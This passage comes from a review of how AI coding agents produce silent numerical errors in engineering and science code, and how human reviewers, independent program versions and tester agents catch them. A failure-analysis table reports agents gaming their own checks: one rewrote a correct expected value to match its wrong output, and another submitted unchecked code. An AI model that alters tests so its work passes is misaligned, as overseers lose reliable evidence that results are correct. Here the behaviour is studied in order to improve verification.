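Using the furnace temperature of 1,273 K in step 2 gives 14.6 m/s, which is probably where GPT's value came from. That speed is reasonable for gas that has already warmed up, but the gas at the inlet is still at 300 K. Once the model included heating, it would have applied the thermal expansion a second time, raising the speed to about 62 m/s.

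The stage 3 test required the speed at the centre of the tube to be twice the inlet speed. The two speeds are 6.9 and 3.45 m/s with the correct value and 29.2 and 14.6 m/s with the wrong one, so both pairs pass. The stage 4 test had the same weakness, because it compared the speed of the hot gas with that of the cold gas. Multiplying every speed by the same factor leaves these ratios unchanged, so the tests could confirm only relative speeds.

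The error lasted for 13 prompts, until the researcher exposed it by recalculating the speed in stage 6, which takes a few minutes with a pocket calculator. The error was about as large as the factor of 4.45 that led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter.

### How far one case can be generalised

The study shows that fairly recent assistants can make these errors, and it gives enough detail to explain why particular tests missed them. It cannot show how common the errors are, because the 71 prompts were steps in four attempts at the same reactor, and a mistake in one step often affected the next. The user also matters. An expert in gas flow might have noticed the inlet speed immediately, and a different newcomer might have accepted the false methane loss.

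Chiang and He also compare the assistants, warning that GPT tends to carry wrong numbers forward and that Claude tends to defend incomplete equations. One operator and two attempts per assistant are too little evidence to establish such tendencies, and GPT made the second kind of error too. The operator also classified the failures, with no independent reviewer.

Even the final models lack a full set of reference values, and nobody fitted the models' reaction rates to measured graphene growth. At one point the deposition constant was about 53 times too small to produce visible graphene, and the replacement was a value that gave plausible results. The corrected models have sound equations for gas flow, but their growth rates are only illustrative.

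### How often code runs and how often it is accurate

*PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) has 645 problems involving heat, fluids, waves and elastic solids. It scores programs first on whether they run, then on accuracy, then on speed.

The test designers found most of the reference values by working backwards. They chose a solution, such as u = x², and put it into an equation, such as u″ = f. The second derivative of x² is 2, so f must be 2. A model then receives the equation with f = 2 and the values of u at the edges, and its program should return x². This gave the designers exact answers to 536 of the 645 problems without running a simulation. They computed the other reference values with a finer mesh and stricter settings.

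The run rate can be badly misleading. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs for Firedrake, a simulation library, 40.2% ran but were not accurate enough and 32.4% passed every stage, so a user who accepted every program that ran would have had more inaccurate results than fully successful ones. With another library, deal.II, 35.1% of Gemini's programs were accurate but too slow, which a user would probably notice.

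Dong and colleagues used 191 problems from this benchmark to test several agents. They report how many programs ran and how many passed, but a pass again required speed as well as accuracy:

| Agent | Model | Ran | Passed | Share of running programs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | GPT-5.1 | 61.8% | 38.2% | 38% |
| CodePDE | Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.4% | 31.9% | 23% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.1 | 48.2% | 40.3% | 16% |
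| AutoPDE | GPT-5.1 | 64.4% | 54.5% | 15% |
| AutoPDE | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 54.5% | 13% |

The last column is an upper limit on the share of running programs with silent errors, because it also counts some programs that were only slow. AutoPDE, the researchers' own agent, writes down the type of equation and a suitable method before it writes any code. CodePDE is also designed for these equations, while the other two are general coding agents.

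The overall figures combine very different results for different kinds of physics. With Claude Opus 4.6, CodePDE's programs ran on all 19 problems about steady waves and passed on 18. On 18 problems about slow, thick fluids, 10 programs ran and only 2 passed. A firm that judged the agent by its results on wave problems would badly overestimate its reliability on thick fluids.

These rates do not directly measure the risk of a dangerous design. In half the problems in *PDEAgent-Bench*, the error had to be below about 0.23% to pass, but a beam calculation that is 0.5% off is usually harmless. On the other hand, Dong and colleagues' prompts included the exact solution for many problems, so an agent could compare its result with the right answer, which an engineer who needs a simulation does not have.

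With up to three attempts, GPT-5.4 improved from 46.0% to 59.8% on the benchmark's main library. After each failure, it received feedback on whether its program had crashed, been inaccurate or been too slow. A user could easily report a crash, but would again need a reference value to report an inaccurate result.

Tests of structural code are mostly simpler. *FEM-Bench* (2025) sets tasks at the level of a first graduate course in mechanics. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) uses its scoring system for both programs and the tests that models write for them. According to the review *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026), no benchmark yet covers the whole process from choosing a method to verifying the final numbers.

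### When better code produces more wrong numbers

A model that writes better code may produce more silent errors, because more of its programs get far enough to return a number. Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?*, tested this with programs for quantum computing, comparing each result with that of an established conventional program. Each model had up to 800 attempts at each type of problem:

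| Problem | Model | Failed attempts | Failures that returned a wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 800 | about 3 |
| Particle physics | GPT-5.2 | 670 | about 478 |
| Hydrogen molecule | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 793 | about 22 |
| Hydrogen molecule | GPT-5.2 | 43 | about 39 |

DeepSeek mostly failed visibly, often because it mixed explanations into its code. On the particle physics problem, GPT-5.2 was better at programming but produced about 160 times as many wrong numbers. The Oracle database queries showed the same pattern once the model had the right column names.

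GPT-5.2 rarely failed on the hydrogen molecule. About 91% of its failures were silent, but that amounted to only 39 wrong numbers. The share of failures that are silent is therefore a poor measure of risk unless the number of failures is also known.

### Units in chemical-reactor models

The engineering benchmarks above rarely separate unit errors from other errors. *Text2Model* does, because its researchers inspected AI-generated models of 26 chemical reactors by hand. They deliberately varied the units in the requests, and the code had to convert them to standard ones. In GPT-4o's code, they counted 50 faulty conversions and 63 equations with conflicting units. These 113 errors, more than four per reactor, made up about 60% of the errors they found in its code.

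The simulation software could have caught some of these errors. The reactor models were in Modelica, a language with built-in types for quantities such as concentration and density, and the software can check whether their units agree. But GPT-4o mostly declared its variables as plain real numbers, so the software had no units to check.

A version of Llama 3.1 8B specially trained on such code consistently used the built-in types. It had no conflicting units in the 26 cases but still made 41 conversion errors. If a model converts a value wrongly and then labels the result with the correct unit, the units agree even though the number is wrong. All of these models are old, and the mix of units was harder than in many real requests, so the counts don't indicate current error rates.

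### A minus sign in lattice physics

Some errors do not involve units. In *LQCDMASTER*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on GPT-5.4 on 70 tasks in lattice quantum chromodynamics, which calculates the behaviour of particles such as protons on a grid of points in space and time. All the agent's programs ran, and the researchers compared each result with that of an expert's program using the same input data.

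The code ran in every case, and 63 of the 70 results (90%) matched the expert's to about 12 decimal places. Three had the wrong overall sign, and four had other, more serious errors. All four came from the 15 tasks with the most complicated particle calculations, which suggests that results on the easier tasks would not have predicted them well.

The sign errors came from a different choice of convention. This is harmless if everyone who uses the result knows about it. Otherwise it can make later calculations wrong, just as a lost minus sign can in company accounts.

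The agent had already reviewed its code, run automatic checks and corrected several ordinary programming mistakes. The four serious failures passed those checks and a test run, and only the comparison with expert results exposed them. Gao and colleagues conclude that people should keep making such comparisons for new kinds of calculation.

These comparisons use up much of the time that the agent saves. For the most complicated tasks, the agent took about 11 minutes, while an expert took about eight hours to write an equivalent program. If an expert has to write a program to check each new calculation, the laboratory saves almost no time at first. It saves time later, when the agent writes variations that the laboratory can check against results it already trusts.

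## Experiments on human checkers

A colleague can check the code by reading it or repeating the calculation, which takes less work than writing a second program. Researchers have measured how often such checks find errors. Most of these studies used spreadsheets, and most were done before AI models were writing spreadsheets.

### How to measure a miss rate

Ordinary work is a poor test of a reviewer, because nobody knows how many errors it contains. Researchers therefore take a file, plant errors in it and ask people to find them. These planted mistakes are called seeded errors, and they give the miss rate directly:

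miss rate = 1 − (seeded errors found / seeded errors planted)

If 20 people each look for the same 10 errors and together find 120 out of a possible 200, the miss rate is 40%.

A firm can use the same method on its own files. Suppose a manager plants 10 errors in a new pricing model, and the reviewer finds six of them plus three genuine ones. If the genuine errors are as hard to find as the planted ones, the reviewer has found about 60% of them, so the model had about five genuine errors and about two remain. If the planted errors are easier to find, this estimate will be too low.

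### Inspecting spreadsheets alone and in groups

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight seeded errors, first alone and then in groups of three. The students found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups.

The groups only pooled their members' lists. They never found an error that all three members had missed alone, and one group lost an error that a member had found. If all the errors had been equally hard and the students equally good, three people would together have missed only 0.37³, or 5%, of the errors. The groups missed more than three times as many, probably because some errors were hard for everyone. For example, if 95% of people find each of four easy errors and 31% find each of four hard ones, one person finds 63% on average, as in the experiment. Three people together find nearly all the easy errors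 but only 67% of the hard ones, or about 84% overall.

Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, compared 13 professionals, most of them accountants, with 34 accounting and finance students. The spreadsheet covered payroll, office expenses and a five-year forecast, and contained 42 seeded errors. Participants got credit only for errors they corrected:

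| Type of error | Number planted | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| Data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Breach of a company rule | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Spelling and similar | 4 | 17% | 11% |

Most of the professionals thought the spelling errors were irrelevant. Excluding the four spelling errors, the professionals corrected about 77% of the errors and the students 63%. Bishop and McDaid also combined the results for every possible group of three students, and the average group would have corrected 81% of all 42 errors.

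These results are fairly typical. Panko's 2016 review reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine spreadsheet experiments with more than 1,000 participants. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes an experiment in which participants found 56% of the errors, and experienced spreadsheet users did no better than inexperienced ones.

People who inspect ordinary program code seem to do worse. Panko cites several experiments in which lone inspectors usually found 40% of the errors or fewer. In one, individuals found 23% and teams of three found 44%. In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, 59 experienced professionals tested a small program by seven methods. In the most effective methods, two people worked independently and then pooled their findings.

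### The errors that people miss

Inspectors find an average of 60% of errors, but the rate varies widely by type of error. According to *Spreadsheet Errors*, they find close to 90% only when someone has mistyped or selected the wrong cell in a short formula. They find far fewer logic errors, omissions and mistakes in long formulas. In one study that Panko reviews, experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of them found each of the three hardest, fewer than 60% found even the simplest, and nobody found all 14.

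Among other errors, Bishop and McDaid planted a scale-factor error in a formula that was supposed to warn when office expenses exceeded 70,000. The formula used 7,000 instead. The correct limit was in the instructions on the spreadsheet, yet only 38% of the professionals fixed the formula. Nearly all of them looked at the cell twice, for an average of less than 15 seconds each time. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the logic so easily that they didn't examine the number. The students did better, at 58%, but there were only 13 professionals, so the difference could be due to chance.

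Checkers also sometimes find an error but fail to fix it. Another formula took its value from the wrong cell on a different sheet. Of the professionals, 38% corrected it, and 46% noticed the problem but replaced the formula with another wrong one.

Omissions are hard to spot because nothing in the file looks wrong. *Hitting the Wall* (Panko, 1996) used the wall-building task described earlier. The most common mistake was forgetting that each crew had two people, which halves the labour cost from $576 to $288 and lowers the bid for a brick wall from $1,373 to $998, still a reasonable-looking price.

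After 20 minutes of training in how to find errors, 19 students then got their own faulty spreadsheets back from Panko. He did not tell them whether the files contained errors. Only three students produced a correct version, and 12 changed nothing. Panko had expected people to do worse on their own work, since the misunderstanding that caused an error could also keep them from seeing it.

Reviewers of AI-generated code should benefit from not having written it, but they often wrote the request. A reviewer who forgot to mention the size of the crew in the request may not notice that it is missing from the code.

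### How sure people are of their work

The students in Panko's 1999 experiment were overconfident when they inspected the spreadsheet on their own. *Spreadsheet Errors* reports that people who had just built a spreadsheet gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that they had made an error, but 86% of them had made one. When the researchers told the class this and asked who thought they were among the 14% who had made no errors, well over half raised their hands.

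Panko (2008), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, tested a way to make developers less confident and more accurate, with modest success. Panko found no evidence that looking over a spreadsheet for reasonableness removes many errors or reliably catches the most serious ones. A reviewer's statement that a file "looks fine" is therefore weak evidence, especially if the reviewer only glanced at the results.

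### Second checks of drug doses

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check high-risk drugs before a patient receives them. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 review, distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the second nurse already knows the first nurse's answer and is asked to confirm it. A signature on the form does not show which kind took place.

The child in the earlier example weighs 10 kg and needs 0.5 mL of a liquid drug. If a nurse draws up 5 mL and asks a colleague to confirm it, the colleague may simply agree. A colleague who works out the volume from the child's weight before seeing the syringe should get 0.5 mL and notice the difference.

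Even a separate calculation can repeat an error in the data. If the chart gives the child's weight as 22 because someone entered pounds, both nurses will calculate 1.1 mL. To find this error, the second nurse has to check the weight itself, for example by weighing the child.

Double-checking is common, but the evidence that it reduces errors is weak. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* summarises a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors more than single-checking. Most of the studies in the review did not define independent checking or measure whether nurses did it.

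*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 drugs given after a single check and 2.12 after a double check. The double-check rate was 29% lower, or about one fewer error per 1,160 drugs given. If the nurses would otherwise have made errors at the same rate, the second check missed about 71% of the errors that remained after the first. The researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered in practice. The rates also combine wrong doses with other medication errors, so they cannot show how well a second nurse catches miscalculations.

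Part of the problem may be that each nurse relies on the other. The same article notes that double-checking can spread responsibility in this way, and that it adds to the workload and is vulnerable to interruptions.

An Australian hospital let one nurse check drugs that had previously required two, including drugs that needed a calculation. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* reports four administration errors in seven months under the new policy, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. These numbers are too small to show that single checks are as safe as double checks, and they include only the errors that staff reported.

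Surveys are also hard to interpret. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, the odds of reporting frequent errors were six times as high in Italian units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs as in units that double-checked every drug. The odds were only 1.65 times as high in units with no second check, a difference that could be due to chance. If the checks themselves explained the results, the units without any should have done worst. Some units may have started checking high-risk drugs because they had already noticed many errors.

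### Assigning units by hand

To find a unit error in code, a reviewer has to know which unit each variable should have. In *Assessing the Type Annotation Burden*, Ore, Elbaum and colleagues tested whether programmers could work this out. They showed 71 people short pieces of robotics code, highlighted one variable in each and asked for its unit. The participants chose from 21 options, including "no units" and "other".

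Without help, programmers chose the correct unit for a variable 51% of the time, and a correct answer took 136 seconds on average. At that pace, choosing units for 100 such variables would take almost four hours, and about half would be wrong. Programmers with more than five years of experience scored 56%, which was not clearly better than the rest.

The participants relied mainly on variable names. They were always right about one variable, probably because its value came from a function whose name stated the type of quantity. For two angles with less helpful names, 10 of 12 answers were wrong.

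Some questions came with a suggested unit and a warning that it might be incorrect. A correct suggestion raised accuracy to 73%, while a wrong one lowered it to 28%. Participants adopted 30 of the 137 wrong suggestions, which is close to the total increase in wrong answers.

Professional reviewers might do better than these participants, whom Ore and colleagues recruited online. Three-quarters had less than a year's experience with robotics or similar systems, and none had written the code or could ask its author. However, all had passed a test of basic skill, and a larger study by the same group, *An Empirical Study on Type Annotations*, again found an accuracy of 51%, with 97 developers. In that study, offering three suggestions instead of one kept the benefit of a correct suggestion without the harm of a wrong one.

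### Reviewing code from a machine

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of how 917 students on an introductory programming course dealt with faulty AI-generated code. The students described a task to GPT-4o-mini, which wrote a program in C. If the program was correct, the software usually inserted an error before showing the students the code. In one case, a program meant to count the negative numbers in a list counted each of them twice.

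When students chose to edit by hand a first program that had a planted error, 92% of attempts succeeded before they asked the model for help again. The figure was 63% for errors that the model had made itself, which often came from a misunderstanding of the task and needed larger repairs.

The 92% success rate and the 60% in spreadsheet inspections measure different things. The researchers had warned the students to expect mistakes, and the software ran each program against hidden tests and showed which test had failed. Unlike a reviewer faced with a silent error, the students therefore knew that the code was wrong and had an example of a wrong result.

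In one experiment, summarised in the US National Science Foundation's research repository, 40 professional developers with a median of six years' experience repaired real bugs in Java programs. Some received a suggested repair that passed every available test but was still wrong. This reduced their odds of success by 65% compared with having only the tests. At that rate, a 50% chance of success would fall to about 26%. The misleading repairs affected experienced developers about as much as novices. They came from specialised repair tools, so a chatbot's suggestions could have a larger or smaller effect.

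### Whether tidy code makes reviewers careless

AI-generated code usually has clear names, neat formatting and helpful comments. A reviewer might take this as a sign of quality and read less carefully.

The experiments give some support to the worry that tidy code can make errors harder to notice. Both the wrong unit suggestions and the misleading repairs made people less accurate. A variable name can also act as a suggestion. If a model names a variable "weight_kg" but the database stores pounds, the name suggests the wrong unit to the reviewer. In messier code that used the name "w", the reviewer might have looked up the unit.

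But clear code also makes errors easier to find. The programmers in the unit experiment reached many of their correct answers by using names. Panko thought poor layout was one reason so few students could repair their own spreadsheets. The students who worked with GPT-4o-mini were better at repairing code that was almost correct, although the failed tests had already alerted them to a problem.

None of these experiments changed only the tidiness of the code, so they support only the narrower conclusion that a wrong cue misleads people, whether or not the code around it is neat. A direct test would put the same unit error in a tidy and an untidy version of one program and compare how often reviewers miss it. Until someone runs that test, reviewers would do well to check units against the source of the data rather than the names in the code.

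### More code for the same reviewers

Even if AI-generated code is more accurate than a person's, more errors can get through because there is more of it. Suppose an analyst writes 20 scripts a month, 5% of them are wrong, and a reviewer misses 40% of the wrong ones. With an AI model, the analyst produces 200 scripts and the error rate halves:

| | Without AI | With AI | With AI and a hurried reviewer |
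|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts a month | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong scripts | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Miss rate | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Undetected wrong scripts | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |

If the miss rate stays the same, the number of undetected errors rises fivefold. To keep that number at 0.4, the model would have to make errors at a tenth of the analyst's rate.

The miss rate would probably rise if the reviewer had ten times as many scripts to read, so the third column assumes that it doubles. The 80% figure is invented, but the direction of the change is well established. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), which applies research on human error to spreadsheets, warns that inspectors find fewer errors when they work faster. It recommends inspecting no more than about 200 lines of code at a time, for no more than about two hours.

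An agent can write 2,000 lines in an afternoon. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need 20 hours to inspect them, and a team of three would need 60 person-hours. Spreadsheets are no quicker to inspect. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley*, students took about 45 minutes to inspect a file with only about 20 different formulas, so at that rate 400 formulas would take 15 hours.

Reviewers with less time can check fewer formulas, so they probably find fewer errors. Bishop and McDaid recorded which cells their participants selected, and the number of cells inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in how many errors they corrected. More careful participants may simply have inspected more cells and corrected more errors, but a reviewer still has to look at a formula to find an error in it.

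Organisations can also hand some of the reading to another AI model, which does not get tired but may share the first model's mistakes.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

Reviewers at work have some advantages over the people in these experiments. They may know last month's total, or be able to ask a colleague whether revenue includes refunds. Sutter County noticed its overpayment without inspecting any formulas. Reviewers can also run the code on a case with a known answer, while participants in spreadsheet experiments usually have only the file and a page of instructions.

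Researchers choose which errors to plant, and a model may also make other kinds. Finding 90% of typing slips helps an inspector little if the model rarely makes them and more often misreads the instructions. A firm measuring its own miss rate should therefore plant the kinds of error its model has made.

The greatest difference between these experiments and review at work may be that participants know there are errors to find. Bishop and McDaid planted 42 errors in three worksheets and asked people to correct them, and many participants saw the exercise as an interesting challenge. At work, a reviewer may have other tasks waiting and read 50 correct scripts before meeting a wrong one, which leaves much less reason to look closely. Experimental inspections of 30 or 45 minutes are too short to measure how much this raises the miss rate.

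## Experiments on AI checkers and independent versions

One program can check another if someone runs both on the same data and compares the results. If each program is wrong 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both are wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. When only one is wrong, the results differ and someone can investigate.

This calculation doesn't hold when the programs' errors have a common cause. If half of each program's errors come from a sentence in the instructions that misleads both, both are wrong at least 5% of the time. They will also tend to return the same wrong number, so comparing them won't reveal the error. Unrelated errors usually produce different numbers, which a comparison can still detect.

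### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers were already relying on independently written programs in the 1980s. The Airbus A310 had two for its wing flaps, and the system disconnected if their results differed by too much. Other designs used three or more programs and took a majority vote, a method called N-version programming.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working alone from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, a task that takes a fair amount of geometry. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference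 program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. Given these individual failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot the 180° case. One student's program failed 231 times for this reason. Another's failed 37 times, and the first program also failed each of those times.

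The 200 tests could easily miss such faults. In one program, a single wrong letter in a list of coordinates caused 1,297 failures in the million cases. There is a 77% chance that 200 random tests would miss a fault that rare.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment, calling the student programmers' working methods casual, the problem small and the testing inadequate. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In their own later experiment with six programs, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

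In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the critics had tested their own programs for independence. A NASA group ran that test on 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one the critics favoured, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

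Knight and Leveson had the better evidence on that narrow question, but they never concluded that extra versions are useless, and their figures show a clear benefit. A single program failed in about 700 of a million cases on average, and a majority vote of three failed in about 40. If the versions had failed independently, that number would have been about one.

### The same experiment with AI agents

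In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification to AI agents. They made 69 attempts using five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the 200 tests. If failures had been independent, 115 joint failures would have been expected in a million cases, but 429 occurred.

The most common fault was again in the geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, a circle of radius 5 contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the faulty program wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

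Changing the programming language did not reliably help. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, they failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues also took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, which they describe as strong evidence for the method. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the 387, and a vote easily overrules a single bad program. Voting removed the isolated errors but not the shared ones. About 68% of the groups never failed, while the other 32% failed in about 416 cases each, close to the maximum of 419 for any group.

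This was one specification, and it has been public for 40 years. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming problems and 12 mostly older models. After programs that failed three basic tests were discarded, 66% of pairs of the remaining programs for an average problem failed together significantly more often than expected by chance.

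A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, so a team that wants a second version would benefit more from using a different model.

### How often different models share a mistake

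Models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so they can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

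In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different developers made forecasts on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Neither figure applies directly to code. Some agreement on wrong answers to multiple-choice questions is coincidence, because each question has only a few wrong options, while a calculation can go wrong in many ways. Forecasters can also share an error because an event surprised everyone.

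It is unclear whether better models will share fewer errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models were wrong, the more accurate ones agreed with each other more often, as did models from the same developer. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones. The studies used different tasks and measures, so both could be right. To find out how independent two models are, a firm will have to test them on its own kind of work.

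### Writing a program and writing its tests

A second model can also check a program by writing tests for it. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, released in November 2026, measured both skills on 17 engineering tasks. The tasks use the finite element method, a mesh-based way to calculate how structures move and deform. They include a bending plate, a vibrating block and metal that stays deformed after the load is removed.

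Fifteen models attempted each task five times without running any code. A program counted as correct only if it matched the reference program on every prescribed input. In a separate exercise, the models wrote tests. A test succeeded if it accepted the reference program and rejected faulty ones that the researchers had prepared. The table shows five of the models:

| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
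|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% |

The model that did best at programming was mediocre at testing, and GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third at testing despite getting almost half of its programs wrong. The two columns measure different things, so GPT-6 Astra's scores of 82.4% and 82.6% do not mean that it is equally good at programming and testing. But the rankings differ enough that a model's coding score is a poor basis for choosing a checker.

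### One success in three, or three in three

The study reports two further scores. Pass@3 is the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and Pass³ is the probability that all three do. With c successes in five trials, the researchers estimate them by looking at every possible group of three trials:

Pass@3 = 1 − (groups with no success / all groups)

Pass³ = groups with three successes / all groups

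Suppose three of the five trials succeed. There are ten ways to pick three trials from five. Since only two trials failed, every group contains at least one success, and Pass@3 is 100%. Only one group consists of the three successes, so Pass³ is 10%. The other possibilities are:

| Successes in five trials | Pass@3 | Pass³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 10% |
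| 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

A high Pass@3 is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right, which usually requires a reference value. Pass³ is a better guide for a firm that runs an agent repeatedly and accepts what it produces.

Six of the models also worked as agents, running and revising their code in two setups. In the simpler one, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of getting at least one of three attempts right (Pass@3) and a 77.1% chance of getting all three right (Pass³). The three attempts would therefore include both right and wrong programs 19.4% of the time, and comparing them would usually reveal a disagreement. All three would be wrong the remaining 3.5% of the time, and a comparison would then help only if they were wrong in different ways.

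No model working as a single agent exceeded a Pass³ of 78.8%. Running code did not always help. GPT-5.6 Luna's Pass@3 rose from 70.6% to 80.6% in the simpler setup, but its Pass³ stayed at about 38%.

### Six ways the agents' own checks failed

The agents submitted 249 programs that turned out to be wrong. All of them had done some checking first. The researchers sorted the weaknesses in these checks into six types, and one submission could have several:

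| Weakness | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests covered too few situations | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| Checks were too general | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 relied on properties such as symmetry, which its faulty program also had |
| Test and code shared an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material property and used the same misreading to calculate the expected answers |
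| Agent changed the test to fit the result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong one |
| Agent changed the code after testing | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna revised a formula after its tests had passed and submitted it unchecked |
| Tests were too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring |

The first two weaknesses occurred together in 55% of the submissions. A cube is a convenient test because its sides are equal and its corners square, but that regularity can make a mistake in the geometry cancel out. Many correct solutions must be symmetric, but symmetry doesn't prove a solution correct, because many wrong ones have it too. Similarly, the low Damköhler number that Claude cited in defence of its graphene reactor was accurate but irrelevant.

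A shared error is harder to detect because more tests of the same kind will also pass. In the earlier cantilever example, code that treats 1,000 pounds-force as 1,000 newtons returns a deflection of 1.59 mm. If the agent makes the same mistake when calculating the expected answer, it also gets 1.59 mm and the test passes. Testing a hundred other loads in the same way would not reveal the error.

A program can pass the lenient test and still be wrong. For example, if a beam should sag by 0.5 mm and the test allows an error of 1 mm, a program that always returns zero will pass. In the actual case, GPT-5.6 Luna's program failed all six of the researchers' checks.

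These shares are approximate because the three AI models that classified the submissions agreed completely on only 104 of the 249, and a fourth model decided the rest. The study also analysed only wrong submissions. Many correct programs may have had equally narrow tests, so the 73.1% is not the probability that a program with narrow tests is wrong.

### Giving the tests to a second agent

The researchers then divided the work between two agents, a coder that wrote the program and a tester that checked it. The tester received the same task description and a runnable copy of the program, but could not read the source code or the coder's conversation. It wrote its own tests, described any problems to the coder and kept the tests for later versions. Only the tester could approve the final submission, which prevented untested last-minute changes.

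In one trial, Fable's first version of a program for rubber-like material matched a known textbook solution almost perfectly. Astra, the tester, tried other loads and shapes. Seven of its 15 tests failed, and four still failed after a correction. Astra then moved every point on the object's edge by the same distance. Every point inside should have moved that distance too, but one did not. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, and its third version passed 27 tests and the researchers' own evaluation.

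With Astra as coder and Fable as tester, Pass³ was 88.8% and Pass@3 was 97.6%, the highest scores in the study. The pair succeeded in all five trials on 15 of the 17 tasks, in three trials on another task and in one trial on the last. Pass³ is therefore (15 × 100% + 10% + 0%) / 17, or 88.8%. With the roles reversed, Pass³ was 84.7%.

The researchers reasonably call this part of the study exploratory. It used one pair of models and only 17 tasks, and they designed it in response to other agents' failures on those same tasks. Neither Fable nor Astra had worked alone as an agent, so the only comparison is with their scores when they could not run code (79.4% and 68.8%). Some of the improvement may therefore come from running and revising the program rather than from the separate tester. The researchers recommend comparing the pair with a single agent that has the same computing budget.

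Of the 170 submissions the testers approved across the two arrangements, 16 failed the independent evaluation. These figures alone don't give the testers' miss rate, which also depends on how many wrong versions they sent back.

### When repeated answers agree

An easier check is to ask the same model several times and trust an answer it gives repeatedly. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, tested this by having GPT-4o-mini, an older model, write eight database queries for each of 800 questions. The query it wrote most often was correct for only 45% of the questions.

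Richardson compared this with other signals, including a verifier, which is a model that checks whether the query matches the question. The table shows how often each signal ranks a randomly chosen correct query above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Signal | Correct query ranked higher |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 50.0% |
| The eight queries return the same result | 61.3% |
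| The eight queries have the same text | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini as verifier | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o as verifier | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as verifier | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o and Claude combined | 82.2% |

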